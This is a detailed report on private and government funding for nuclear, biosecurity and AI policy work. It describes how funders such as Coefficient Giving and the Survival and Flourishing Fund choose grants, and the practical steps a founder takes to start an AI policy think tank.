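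Toma thought the shock might do some good. She wrote that a funder can keep a weak organisation on "philanthropic life-support" for years by being its only donor and never giving it enough to succeed. Some groups might do better to merge or close.

### Who pays for nuclear work now

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation endowed by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, is now the largest private funder and has awarded more than $160 million for nuclear security since 1983. In January 2026 it announced grants to 20 organisations (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026).

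Longview has four full-time staff making nuclear grants and has made more than 50 such grants. It does not publish a yearly total for its nuclear fund, but Manifund reports that Longview directed over $75 million to all causes in 2025, including over $60 million to AI, which leaves roughly $15 million for everything else, including nuclear weapons. The Ploughshares Fund, in San Francisco, raises money from other donors and has traditionally made many small grants. In 2008 and 2009 it made 191, averaging about $55,000. Its chief executive, Emma Belcher, previously ran MacArthur's nuclear programme. After MacArthur left the field, the Skoll Foundation said it planned to stay.

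In April 2025 Carnegie Corporation of New York organised a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The members promised up to $10.2 million, including up to $4 million from Carnegie over two years, according to Carnegie's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish funder, joined later.

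The first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the members chose 12, worth $5.44 million in total. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $600,000 to study whether inspectors could verify compliance with the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit. When the consortium began, Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reported that grants would probably be at least $500,000, but nine of the 12 were smaller. Money was scarcer than ideas. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising proposals at over $68 million, more than 12 times what the consortium awarded.

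These grants are a poor substitute for MacArthur's because they fund specific projects, whereas much of MacArthur's money was general support. Pooling also leaves a rejected applicant with fewer other funders to try. Longview helped pay for ten of the 12 projects and Carnegie for eight, so a group the consortium rejects has already been turned down by several of the field's main funders.

### Private money for biological risk

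Coefficient Giving committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by September 2026. These sums cover technical projects as well as policy. In 2024 it still gave less to biosecurity than private donors gave to nuclear work.

Biosecurity had already lost one major funder in 2010, when the Sloan Foundation ended a programme that had spent an average of about $4 million a year. In 2013, Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group counted only three grants for work on chemical, biological and radiological weapons, worth $0.2 million together, compared with 125 for nuclear issues. Their count may have missed grants that foundations classed as public health, but it suggests there was little private money for biosecurity before Open Philanthropy began funding the field.

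The OpenAI Foundation may become a second large funder. In July 2026 it named Dan Wattendorf to lead its work on biological defences. BlueDot Impact offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people starting organisations in AI safety or biosecurity, and all ten of the projects it was asking founders to take on in November 2026 were in biosecurity. BlueDot makes its own funding decisions, but its money is only partly independent of Coefficient Giving, which supplied over a third of the $71 million BlueDot has raised. Halcyon Futures, which helps to start organisations, gives new nonprofits up to $3 million.

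### Government contracts in biosecurity

Governments pay for most practical defences against epidemics. A company has little reason to develop a smallpox vaccine when nobody has smallpox, so the US health department pays firms to develop such products and buys them for a national stockpile. It does this through its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). Federal departments also hire universities and research institutes to model outbreaks, train officials and run exercises.

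A government contract gives a policy institute income and regular contact with officials, but an institute that needs the next contract has a reason to soften its criticism of the department that awards it. A change of government can also end the work quickly.

In 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can adapt quickly to a new virus. The projects were worth almost $500 million, more than seven times what Coefficient Giving committed to biosecurity that year. The closure of the US Agency for International Development also ended much of the American support for detecting outbreaks abroad. Most of this money had gone to companies, laboratories and health services, so the cuts affected policy groups mainly by removing officials and programmes they had worked with. Philanthropy cannot replace sums of this size, but it can pay for people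 to argue that Congress should restore them.

### How the three fields compare

| | Nuclear | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private money | About $45 million a year | $65 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving alone | $566 million in 2025 |
| Number of private funders | Fewer than ten of any size | One very large, a few smaller | 13 on Manifund's list |
| Largest funder's share | Roughly a fifth; a third or more under MacArthur | Probably well over half | 72% in 2025, 54% expected in 2026 |
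| Government money | Large for official programmes, small for policy groups | Large, especially for vaccines and surveillance | Mostly for technical research |

The AI total includes technical research, while most of the nuclear money pays for policy research, education and unofficial diplomacy. The earlier estimate for AI policy, $160 million to $305 million, is a fairer comparison and is still about four to seven times the nuclear total.

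Two of the shares are rough estimates. Carnegie's is its $8.2 million in grants plus about $2 million a year for the consortium, divided by $45 million. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity share would be below half only if other private donors gave more than $65 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the most likely source of that much money, had not yet started giving.

According to Longview Philanthropy, the US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on civilian work to reduce nuclear risk, such as inspections and arms control, and that budget also faces proposed cuts. The money mostly pays for the government's own programmes, so nuclear policy groups are at less risk than biosecurity groups from cancelled government contracts, but at more risk if a foundation changes its priorities.

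The nuclear field also has very little money for political work. Toma knew of only two groups focused on nuclear weapons, Ploughshares and the Council for a Livable World, that did sustained lobbying or election work. AI safety donors paid for far more of this work in a single midterm campaign.

### What MacArthur's exit suggests about AI

MacArthur left in an orderly way, with almost three years' notice and large final grants, and a new funder was arriving as it left. Most of its established grantees were still anxious at the end. They could not have kept their funding by doing good work, because MacArthur based its decision to leave on its own targets and deadlines. The timing was also bad. Russia invaded Ukraine a year after grantees heard the news, and in February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired without a successor.

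If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI work, the gap would be much harder to fill than the one MacArthur left in nuclear funding. The other nuclear funders were giving about $32 million a year and needed to increase that by roughly half to make up the loss. To replace Coefficient Giving, the other AI funders on Manifund's list would have had to give 3.6 times the $157 million they gave in 2025.

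The comparison is weaker as a forecast. Coefficient Giving has so far responded to urgency by raising its budget, and unlike MacArthur, it has not set a deadline for a particular international agreement. AI also has many more potential donors. If even a small part of the wealth Anthropic's founders have promised to give away reached AI policy groups, it could replace Coefficient Giving's policy grants. Nuclear groups had no comparable prospect.

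Other differences make AI groups more fragile. Many are only a few years old and have had little time to build reserves or recruit small donors. Their staff can often earn far more at an AI company, so a group that goes six months between grants might lose people it could not rehire. Much of the expected new money would come from people who own shares in AI companies, some of whom may not want to support groups that seek to restrict those companies.

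## How funders choose

The same application can succeed with one funder and fail with another, because funders gather different information and let different people make the final decision. Coefficient Giving relies on professional staff who investigate one proposal at a time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) feeds the opinions of a dozen part-time evaluators into an algorithm. Some smaller funders give a budget to a person they trust and let that person spend it.

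### Staff investigation at Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving finds most of its AI grants through its own research, according to Manifund, but it also publishes open calls. Applicants to a biosecurity call in spring 2026 began with a statement of interest of at most 500 words, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*.

A staff member, called the investigator, takes charge of each promising proposal. She studies the plan and budget, talks to the applicants and often reshapes the project with them. She can also draw on what her colleagues learned from earlier grants, including information that outside donors wouldn't see.

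She then judges whether the grant clears the "bar", the minimum return that Coefficient Giving expects from its money. In simplified form, the test is:

*p* × *V* / *C* ≥ *b*

Here *p* is how much the grant raises the probability of a good outcome, *V* is the value of that outcome, *C* is the cost, and *b* is what a dollar achieves in the weakest grant the funder would still make. A useful project can fail this test, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. For policy work, *p* is a guess, and two careful investigators could disagree about it by a factor of ten.

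In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and reduced the active approval needed for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Applicants to its open calls can wait up to three months. The average grant in its main AI fund also rose, from $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in the first ten months of 2026. The 2026 figure excludes the $160 million for Resolution, which is missing from the public list used to calculate it.

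When a grant is running out, the investigator decides whether to recommend a renewal, and she may encourage a strong grantee to ask for more. The $68 million for Epoch AI is more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. But staff cannot re-examine every grantee every few months, so a group that finds a good use for another $1 million may have to wait for its next review.

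Two people can approve a bad grant more easily than a committee can, but failing to fund good proposals is probably the more common error. A proposal advances only if an investigator has the time and interest to pursue it, and staff time is scarce. If the investigator wrongly doubts a policy group, the group has few other funders to ask, because Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's money.

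Other funders with professional staff work in much the same way. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. According to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), the initial form takes less than an hour and applicants will get a decision within eight weeks.

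### Recruiting founders

In active grantmaking, the funder decides which organisation is missing and recruits someone to found it. Coefficient Giving's staff might study how countries could check one another's compliance with an AI agreement, and conclude that nobody is working on an important part of the problem. They would then outline an organisation, search for a founder, persuade her to leave her job, and help her plan and hire, all before there is a grant to approve.

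A founder who submits an ordinary application has already done most of the work of creating a new organisation. Suppose an investigator spends 50 hours on a $1 million renewal and 400 hours on creating a new organisation that receives $2 million. The new organisation takes four times as much staff time per dollar, and more if some searches fail to find a founder. Coefficient Giving spends the extra time because it has not received good applications to fill many of the gaps it sees. It has closed one of its open calls to free staff for this work.

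Active grantmaking also makes it harder for staff to be objective. An investigator who designed an organisation and persuaded someone to lead it will find it hard to conclude that the plan is weak, and requiring approval from just one other person does little to counter her enthusiasm.

### How the S-process divides a budget

Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the S-process for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The "S" stands for simulation, because donors and evaluators can try different settings and see where the money would go before they decide.

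An applicant first has to persuade a "speculator", one of about 40 people who each have $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says that over 95 per cent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one of these grants. This figure leaves out the applicants whom every speculator turned down, so it is not a success rate.

Each evaluator then draws a curve for every applicant she wants to support, showing how much she values each further dollar. The curve can only fall as the applicant receives more. In the simplest version, she enters the value of the first dollar and the amount at which more money would be useless. Evaluators read one another's notes, argue and revise their curves. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each of them direct a further dollar.

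The algorithm then distributes the budget in small steps. At each step, it finds the evaluator with the highest current value on the donor's curves and gives money to the applicant whom that evaluator currently values most. Both values then fall, and the algorithm repeats the comparison until the budget is spent. The donor can still adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a donor has $600,000, two evaluators called Ana and Ben, and three applicants. Every curve is a straight line, and the money is allocated in steps of $100,000.

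| Applicant | Ana: value of first dollar | Ana: falls to zero at | Ben: value of first dollar | Ben: falls to zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research institute | 10 | $500,000 | 4 | $400,000 |
| Fellowship | 7 | $350,000 | 5 | $500,000 |
| Lobbying group | 0 | – | 9 | $300,000 |

The donor assigns a value of 12 to the first dollar Ana directs and 9 to the first dollar Ben directs. The value of each additional dollar falls by 2 for every $100,000 an evaluator directs, reaching zero at $600,000 for Ana and $450,000 for Ben.

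| Step | Donor's value for Ana | Donor's value for Ben | Who directs the $100,000 | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | Ana | Institute (10) |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | Ana | Institute (8, against 7 for the fellowship) |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | Ben | Lobbying group (9) |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | Ana | Fellowship (7, against 6 for the institute) |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | Ben | Lobbying group (6, against 4 for the fellowship) |
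| 6 | 6 | 5 | Ana | Institute (6, against 5 for the fellowship) |

The institute receives $300,000, the lobbying group $200,000 and the fellowship $100,000. Ana thinks the lobbying group is worth nothing, but Ben's enthusiasm is enough to get it funded. If the algorithm had averaged the evaluators' curves, the institute would have received the same amount, but the fellowship, which both like, would have received $200,000 and the lobbying group only $100,000.

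The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)'s *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that the process deliberately favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable. SFF uses averaging for only part of the money, through an artificial evaluator called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of all the real evaluators' curves.

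Ana cannot get more money for her favourites by multiplying all her scores by ten, because the algorithm compares her scores only with one another. But she could pretend to dislike the fellowship and hope that Ben pays for it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who has been an SFF evaluator four times, accepts in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that evaluators can game the process to some extent, but thinks other evaluators would notice.

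A bigger problem for policy work is that Ana has no veto. A clumsy lobbying campaign can damage other groups' relations with legislators, whereas a useless research project wastes only its own grant. If Ana expected such harm, she would have to persuade Ben or the donor not to support the campaign.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

SFF's main round for 2026 had 12 evaluators in three tracks. The Freedom Track looked for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track looked for ways to use AI to give more power to people who have little. SFF expected the three tracks to give $14 million to $28 million in total, but it recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants.

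| Track | Evaluators | Expected ($ million) | Recommended ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | 10–20 | 13.49 |
| Freedom | 3 | 2–4 | 31.22 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2–4 | 8.02 |
| Average of all evaluators | Artificial | No estimate | 10.40 |

Three people in the Freedom Track therefore directed almost half of the money, though not necessarily to projects about freedom, because all the evaluators could consider every eligible application. After the 2025 round, SFF noted that evaluators had crossed between tracks so often that the distinctions meant less. The 2026 total more likely reflects how much Tallinn and Moskovitz trusted those three evaluators.

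SFF told its 12 evaluators to expect 30 hours of work each. They considered about 200 applications, up from about 120 in 2025, so 30 hours would allow each evaluator about nine minutes per application. If all 12 had kept to 30 hours, they would have directed about $175,000 per evaluator-hour.

*SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by a Main Track evaluator, says that the required work took much more than 30 hours and that its writer read no application in full. It also describes evaluators whose curves did not match their opinions. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed them after the essay's writer objected. A fellow evaluator replied that he might be the person described and that the figures made more sense in context, but he endorsed the rest of the criticism.

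Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, replied that evaluators had to skim every application but form opinions on only 50. Even then, they would have just 36 minutes for each of the 50 and no time for anything else. The essay is milder than its title, and its guess is that SFF's grants achieve more than half of what a better process could with the same budget.

Applicants waited just over five months, from the deadline on 22 April to the announcement on 30 September. Some received money sooner, because speculators approved over $8 million in April and May. The announcement came in the month SFF had promised, but SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged that the process had delayed grant decisions, caused confusion and provoked a backlash from some evaluators. SFC had also declined to process some grants that evaluators recommended.

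Part of the confusion concerned a new panel of nine outside organisations. SFC asked them for a positive or negative opinion on 30 to 35 grants that might do harm. Speculators and evaluators received early messages saying that the panel could veto grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) says the panel only advises and calls those messages a miscommunication, for which Ashkie takes responsibility. SFC itself can veto a grant by refusing to process it, which in effect manually adds a blocking power that the algorithm doesn't give Ana.

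The panel's four named members are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Three of them received money in the same round, including just over $1 million for the Foundation for American Innovation, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list. A panel member could therefore be judging a competitor, and only SFC's staff and the donors can see how each member answered.

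SFC can still object after the announcement. On 3 October, SFF withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, although that person had already received a grant from a speculator.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, is a faster version of the S-process that is open to many donors. Applicants answer only four questions. Evaluators can ignore subjects they know little about and can recommend organisations that never applied. Some people also have a budget for immediate grants, which the next round repays.

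Donors can see the applications and almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. When two of them want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $8 million and the other $2 million, they pay $400,000 and $100,000 towards a $500,000 grant. This reduces the incentive to go last, which Lightcone Commons describes on its website. Each donor would otherwise prefer to let others fund a shared priority first, so that she has more left for the causes only she cares about.

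The platform has now chosen the recipients for its first round. One of them, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, said on 1 November that it would get $275,000. Applications had closed ten weeks earlier, so the process took about half as long as SFF's.

Evaluators normally receive 2 per cent of the money that donors let them direct. The first round is expected to total $45 million, so their fees would come to at most $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed evaluators. The fee buys more of their time, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what rich donors already like. The platform shares two donors and some evaluators with SFF, so the two are not fully independent.

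### Regranting and open platforms

Regranting avoids most of this procedure. A donor gives someone a budget, and that person makes grants without asking a committee. SFF's speculators are regrantors, with about $20 million between them, up from $4 million when the programme began.

On Manifund, applicants post proposals in public, and donors or regrantors choose among them. The platform moved $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the first ten months of 2026, an average of roughly $42,000 each. It also hosts the Falcon Fund, where the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch leads the grantmaking. A related experiment, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and gave a total of $1 million to 33 projects.

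Smaller grants usually come faster, as these examples show.

| Programme | Usual size of grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average |
| Falcon Fund | $25,000–$150,000 | About a week |
| Astralis and Macroscopic's call | $100,000–$2 million | Up to 8 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving's open calls | Varies | Up to 3 months |
| SFF's main round, 2026 | $549,000 on average | Just over 5 months |

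A policy group that needs a lobbyist for a legislative session starting in January may benefit more from $50,000 in December than from a large grant in March.

A regrantor's main advantage is what she knows about people. Zvi argues that the obviously good projects have probably been funded already, so a donor considering the rest is choosing among projects others passed over. A regrantor who has worked with a founder can tell whether other funders saw a real flaw or had never heard of him. That closeness can also lead her to favour friends, and nobody else has to approve her grants.

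Manifund's openness lets strangers point out mistakes in a proposal, but it suits research better than lobbying. A group that published its list of undecided senators, with the argument it planned to use on each, would help its opponents.

### What funders look for in policy work

Suppose a new group asks for $600,000 to spend a year helping legislators in three states pass laws that require AI companies to report serious accidents. Its director was chief of staff to a state senator and has helped pass two technology bills, but she has never run an organisation.

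A donor first has to decide whether such laws would be good. Zvi tells his readers to rely on their own judgment, especially in AI policy, and not to fund a group on his recommendation if they think its policies are bad.

The next test is the counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose the chance that at least one state passes the law is 30 per cent without the group and 40 per cent with it. The group adds 10 percentage points. If there is also an even chance that another donor would have paid, this donor's money adds only 5 points, and the expected price of a law is:

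$600,000 / 0.05 = $12 million

A donor who thinks such a law is worth $20 million should approve the grant. But if the group adds 3 points instead of 10, the price rises to $40 million and she should refuse. She can't measure which figure is right. The calculation also leaves out any good the other donor does with the $600,000 they save.

Zvi warns against relying too much on this kind of reasoning because organisations respond to it. The group's request looks more urgent if it tells donors that it will stop drafting bills without new money than if it protects that work and threatens to cancel a conference. A group that has built up a reserve looks least in need of help. Donors who always wait until a project is in danger therefore give organisations a reason to put their best work at risk.

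Leadership matters because the plan will probably change. A sponsor may lose an election, or a committee may cut the bill in half, and the director will have to respond without asking her funders. Coefficient Giving gives generously when it believes in a team. Its investigator could phone legislators from both parties and ask what the director did on her two earlier bills. The investigator might then recommend a smaller first grant that pays for an experienced manager. An SFF evaluator with nine minutes would rely much more on the director's reputation, which disadvantages capable founders from outside the field.

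A campaign can also make an issue partisan. If only Democrats sponsored the group's bill, it might pass in one Democratic state but make Republicans elsewhere suspicious of the idea. That could make a federal law less likely, because a bill usually needs support from both parties to get 60 votes in the Senate. A funder might ask the group to recruit a Republican sponsor first, or to include a state that Republicans control. But recruiting takes time, and in a state with a large Democratic majority, the bill could miss the one session in which it would have passed.

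SFC has a related rule against recommending work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. The rule would exclude advertisements that called AI executives murderers but easily allow a bill on accident reports. Protests are harder to classify. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, the fund confused applicants in 2026 by experimenting with eligibility rules meant to keep advocacy from taking a large share of the money. In that round, the fund still recommended about $1.5 million for the global organisation of PauseAI, the protest group.

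## From an idea to a funded organisation

Suppose a former congressional aide wants to start a think tank in Washington to help governments plan for emergencies caused by AI, such as an AI agent that breaks into hospital computers and keeps copying itself. She has a good reputation on one committee, no co-founder and enough savings for four months. Before a large funder pays for a team, she has to show that nobody else is doing the work, that officials want it and that she can do it.

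### Choosing a gap and testing it with officials

The founder could easily duplicate someone else's work. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for would-be founders, recommends talking first to people who might already be working on the problem. If an existing institute has relationships and expertise that a newcomer would need years to build, she might do better to lead a new team there, and Coefficient Giving will consider funding that too. Either way, a funder will want to know whom she talked to and why they aren't doing the work.

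Funders disagree about who should identify the gaps that new projects could fill. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of initiatives it would like to see, though it accepts other ideas. EA Funds, the grantmaking arm of the Centre for Effective Altruism, expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would never have thought to request. That is reasonable in policy work, because officials who lack a plan for an emergency often know this before any funder does.

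A nonprofit founder can't use sales to find out whether people want what she offers, as a company can, so she needs another test. Most officials will politely call a plan for AI emergencies interesting, so she learns more by asking for something that takes them time. She could write two pages on who would be in charge on the first day of an emergency, send them to 15 officials and ask for corrections. If four return the draft with comments and one asks her to brief a colleague, she has evidence to put in a funding application. If nobody answers her second email, she has learned that she needs a different idea before putting much into this one.

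### Finding a co-founder

An aide who knows officials but has never managed staff might look for a co-founder who has. A funder will want evidence that the two have worked together, because a quarrel between founders can end an organisation in its first year.

Catalyze Impact runs an incubator that tests such partnerships in two phases. In the programme it advertised for winter 2024–25, participants spent November and December working online on joint projects. Pairs who wanted to continue, and whom Catalyze judged suitable, then worked together in London in January. They could ask for a stipend and meet a group of seed funders. But Catalyze designed the programme for technical research organisations, so a policy think tank would not qualify.

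BlueDot Impact's *Programs* describes a much shorter test called Incubator Week. Participants spend five days in San Francisco with all expenses paid, and BlueDot encourages them to bring a friend to find out whether they would make good co-founders. If BlueDot backs their pitch, they can get up to $200,000. Five days is enough to improve a pitch, but not to learn much about how two people will behave when a grant is late. In October 2026, BlueDot and Entrepreneurs First, which helps people start companies, announced Fulcrum, a programme that begins with a seven-day remote challenge. BlueDot's other grants pay for policy work, so a policy founder has a better chance at BlueDot than at Catalyze.

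It is hard to tell how many of the organisations from these programmes survive. Catalyze Impact introduced 11 when its first group finished, which was too early to know which ones would last. Manifund reports that Incubator Week has had 50 participants, who have raised more than $10 million from other funders. Halcyon Futures, an incubator and grantmaker, reports 30 new organisations and companies and $500 million in follow-on funding.

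These totals are cumulative, so an organisation that closed after a year would still count among Halcyon's 30. A few companies with rich investors could account for most of the $500 million. A donor would learn more from the share of each year's new organisations that were still operating two years later, especially if compared with the same figure for founders whom the incubator narrowly rejected.

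### The first small grants

BlueDot Impact is also the quickest source of a few thousand dollars. Its *Rapid Grants* program offers up to $20,000. The form takes about 15 minutes, and applicants get a decision in about five days. BlueDot has awarded $4.3 million through 1,362 of these grants, an average of about $3,200. People who have taken its courses or are active in the field have a better chance.

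BlueDot Impact says in *We’ve given out USD50,000 in rapid grants* that it looks for concrete work in progress, a specific cost that is holding the work up, and a reason to believe the work matters. The founder could ask for $6,000 to hire a room and a facilitator for an exercise in which eight officials work through an imaginary AI emergency. The grants cannot fund party-political donations or campaigning, and they must serve BlueDot's charitable or educational purposes, as this exercise would.

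If she needs a salary, two larger BlueDot programmes offer grants of $20,000 to $200,000. A Career Transition Grant pays one person to work full-time for a set period, and BlueDot decides in about two weeks. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* lists policy work among the possible results. Seed Grants pay for the first six to 12 months of a new project or organisation, and decisions take about four weeks. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, it has made 19 Seed Grants, worth $1.5 million in total. The average of $79,000 would support one person for some months but could not pay a team.

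For years, people seeking such a sum usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Manifund counts 100 to 200 LTFF grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025, and the LTFF closed in August 2026. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that other grantmakers had entered the field and that the fund's part-time managers had found work they thought more valuable.

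There was also a legal reason, which matters more to policy founders. The fund was part of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some of the grants the fund's managers most wanted to make, including grants for work close to policy and for non-partisan advocacy, created legal and reputational risks for the charity. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, found that the charity's constraints were limiting what he considered. He thought the constraints were reasonable but did not want to keep working under them.

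The Transformative AI Fund has replaced the LTFF inside the same charity. AI governance is one of the new fund's two main subjects, and the fund's grants will usually be below $150,000. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders don't make grants that small. It accepts that most of these grants will achieve little and hopes that a few great successes will justify the rest.

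The new fund started with only about $1 million, enough for ten grants of $100,000. It aims to reply in six to eight weeks but says it is currently slower. The charity is trying to make legally complicated grants easier, but founders planning any advocacy should still ask about it before applying. Most of the LTFF's remaining money went to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which can fund 501(c)(4) organisations and so suits lobbying groups better.

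In Europe, the technology investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year, according to the GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). His GTR AI Safety Fund chooses people more than projects. It asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to give a first answer within 21 days. The fund can support only non-profit work, and applicants can be based anywhere. Its subjects include international agreements and ways to verify them, so a policy institute could apply.

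Speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) can be larger, since each speculator has several hundred thousand dollars to give. A decision can come within a week, but Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* sets no deadline, and the applicant has to complete the full application for the main round. The grant works as an advance. If the founder receives *Y* from a speculator and the main round later recommends *Z*, she gets a further:

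max(0, *Z* − *Y*)

If she received a $50,000 advance and the main round then recommended $180,000, she would get another $130,000. If it recommended only $30,000, she would keep the $50,000 and get nothing more.

The evaluators' decisions in the main round also determine how much the speculator can give next time. In SFF's example, a speculator with $200,000 makes a $50,000 grant. The evaluators later value the grant highly enough to add $99,000 to her budget, which leaves her with $249,000. This rewards speculators for finding good projects early, but it also gives them a reason to avoid projects they like but the evaluators probably won't.

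### A legal home

Private foundations and donor-advised funds often give only to charities, which the founder doesn't have yet. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding 80 per cent of full applications for charity status within 191 days. A short form takes about three weeks, but only very small charities can use it, and a think tank with three salaries would be too big. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* says that the agency may handle a case sooner if the organisation could lose a pending grant that it needs to keep operating. A funder's letter promising a grant once the organisation has charity status could therefore shorten the wait.

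A group that mainly wants to lobby can start sooner as a 501(c)(4), which has to notify the IRS that it exists but can operate without waiting for approval. It can also apply for formal confirmation of its status, and the IRS decides 80 per cent of those applications within 229 days.

Many new groups avoid the wait by using a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives and administers money for them. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* promises an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. Convergence holds the grants, pays the staff, keeps the accounts and files the tax returns, and charges about 7 per cent of what the project spends. It looks for projects with a budget of at least $100,000 a year, a start within six months and good prospects of funding. Another sponsor, Ashgro, usually charges 5 to 10 per cent of a project's revenue. Northeastern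 University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) gives a typical range of 5 to 15 per cent across all fields.

The founder gives up some control in return. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, a sponsored project legally becomes part of Ashgro, and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee. Some sponsors supervise spending closely, and others leave most decisions to the project. Before she signs, the founder should find out whether the sponsor can veto a publication, and whether she can keep the project's name and unspent money when she leaves.

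Sponsorship also limits lobbying, because the project is part of a charity and shares the sponsor's legal limit with the sponsor's other projects. Ashgro warns that it can devote only limited effort to influencing legislation, such as by publishing a paper in support of an AI safety bill. It is happy to host non-partisan policy research, and mentions a new five-person AI policy group as a good candidate. The emergency-planning think tank would fit because it would mostly advise agencies, but a group founded to pass a particular bill would not.

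Groups that start under fiscal sponsorship can grow much larger. In 2023 the sponsored groups listed in Rethink Priorities' *Seeking expressions of interest* included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Epoch, which has since won one of Coefficient Giving's biggest AI grants. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, by a member of Rethink Priorities' sponsorship team, suggests that groups start with a sponsor and rely on it less as they grow. Rethink Priorities sells sponsorship, but the advice makes financial sense. A group that spends $3 million a year would pay $210,000 at a 7 per cent fee, enough to hire its own finance staff.

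### First hires and the seed grant

If a sponsor runs the payroll, the founder's first hire can be an analyst instead of an office manager. But funders want to see a team before they give money, and good candidates want funding secured before they leave their jobs. To get round this, she can ask two people to agree in writing to join if the grant arrives, and name them in the application. A funder of this think tank would be glad to see someone on the team who has worked in an emergency agency. Coefficient Giving encourages founders to budget for competitive salaries and tells people worried about pay that it can usually solve the problem.

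Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is now the largest source of funding open to new AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving is looking for what it calls "philanthropic founders", people with an entrepreneur's drive who want to solve problems that markets ignore. It takes applications, sends out talent scouts, pays for successful referrals and helps host pitch days.

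Tailwind has three levels of funding. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million pay for 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team, and applicants don't need a legal entity. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million last 18 to 36 months and require a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor. A founder whose first tests go well can ask for a seed grant after three months. Scale funding runs from $20 million to $200 million or more.

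Applicants begin with an expression of interest. Coefficient Giving invites the promising ones to send a proposal and then attend a short pitch meeting, after which it aims to decide quickly. It doesn't promise to answer everyone, and it automatically filters out submissions that appear to be written by AI or are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

Policy founders can apply to Tailwind, but it seems designed for people with other backgrounds. Coefficient Giving lists machine learning, secure hardware, auditing, communication and starting companies among the experience that particularly interests it, but not government. The seed grants are also large for a think tank. Even the smallest, spread over the full 36 months, comes to about $667,000 a year, which is more than a three-person team in Washington needs. A small policy group would therefore fit best at the pre-seed level, unless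 it planned to grow quickly.

Halcyon Futures, another possible source of funding, makes seed grants and pays up to $500,000 to help a person change careers. The only way to apply is by email.

| Source | Amount | Time to a decision | Policy and lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days | Policy work yes; no party-political campaigning |
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | About 4 weeks | Policy work on AI safety or biosecurity fits; lobbying unclear |
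| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, longer at present | AI governance yes; advocacy was legally difficult for its predecessor |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | First answer within 21 days | International agreements yes; lobbying unclear |
| SFF speculation grants | From budgets of $400,000–$500,000 per speculator | From one week, with no deadline | Policy yes; lobbying harder, because most grants come from a donor-advised fund |
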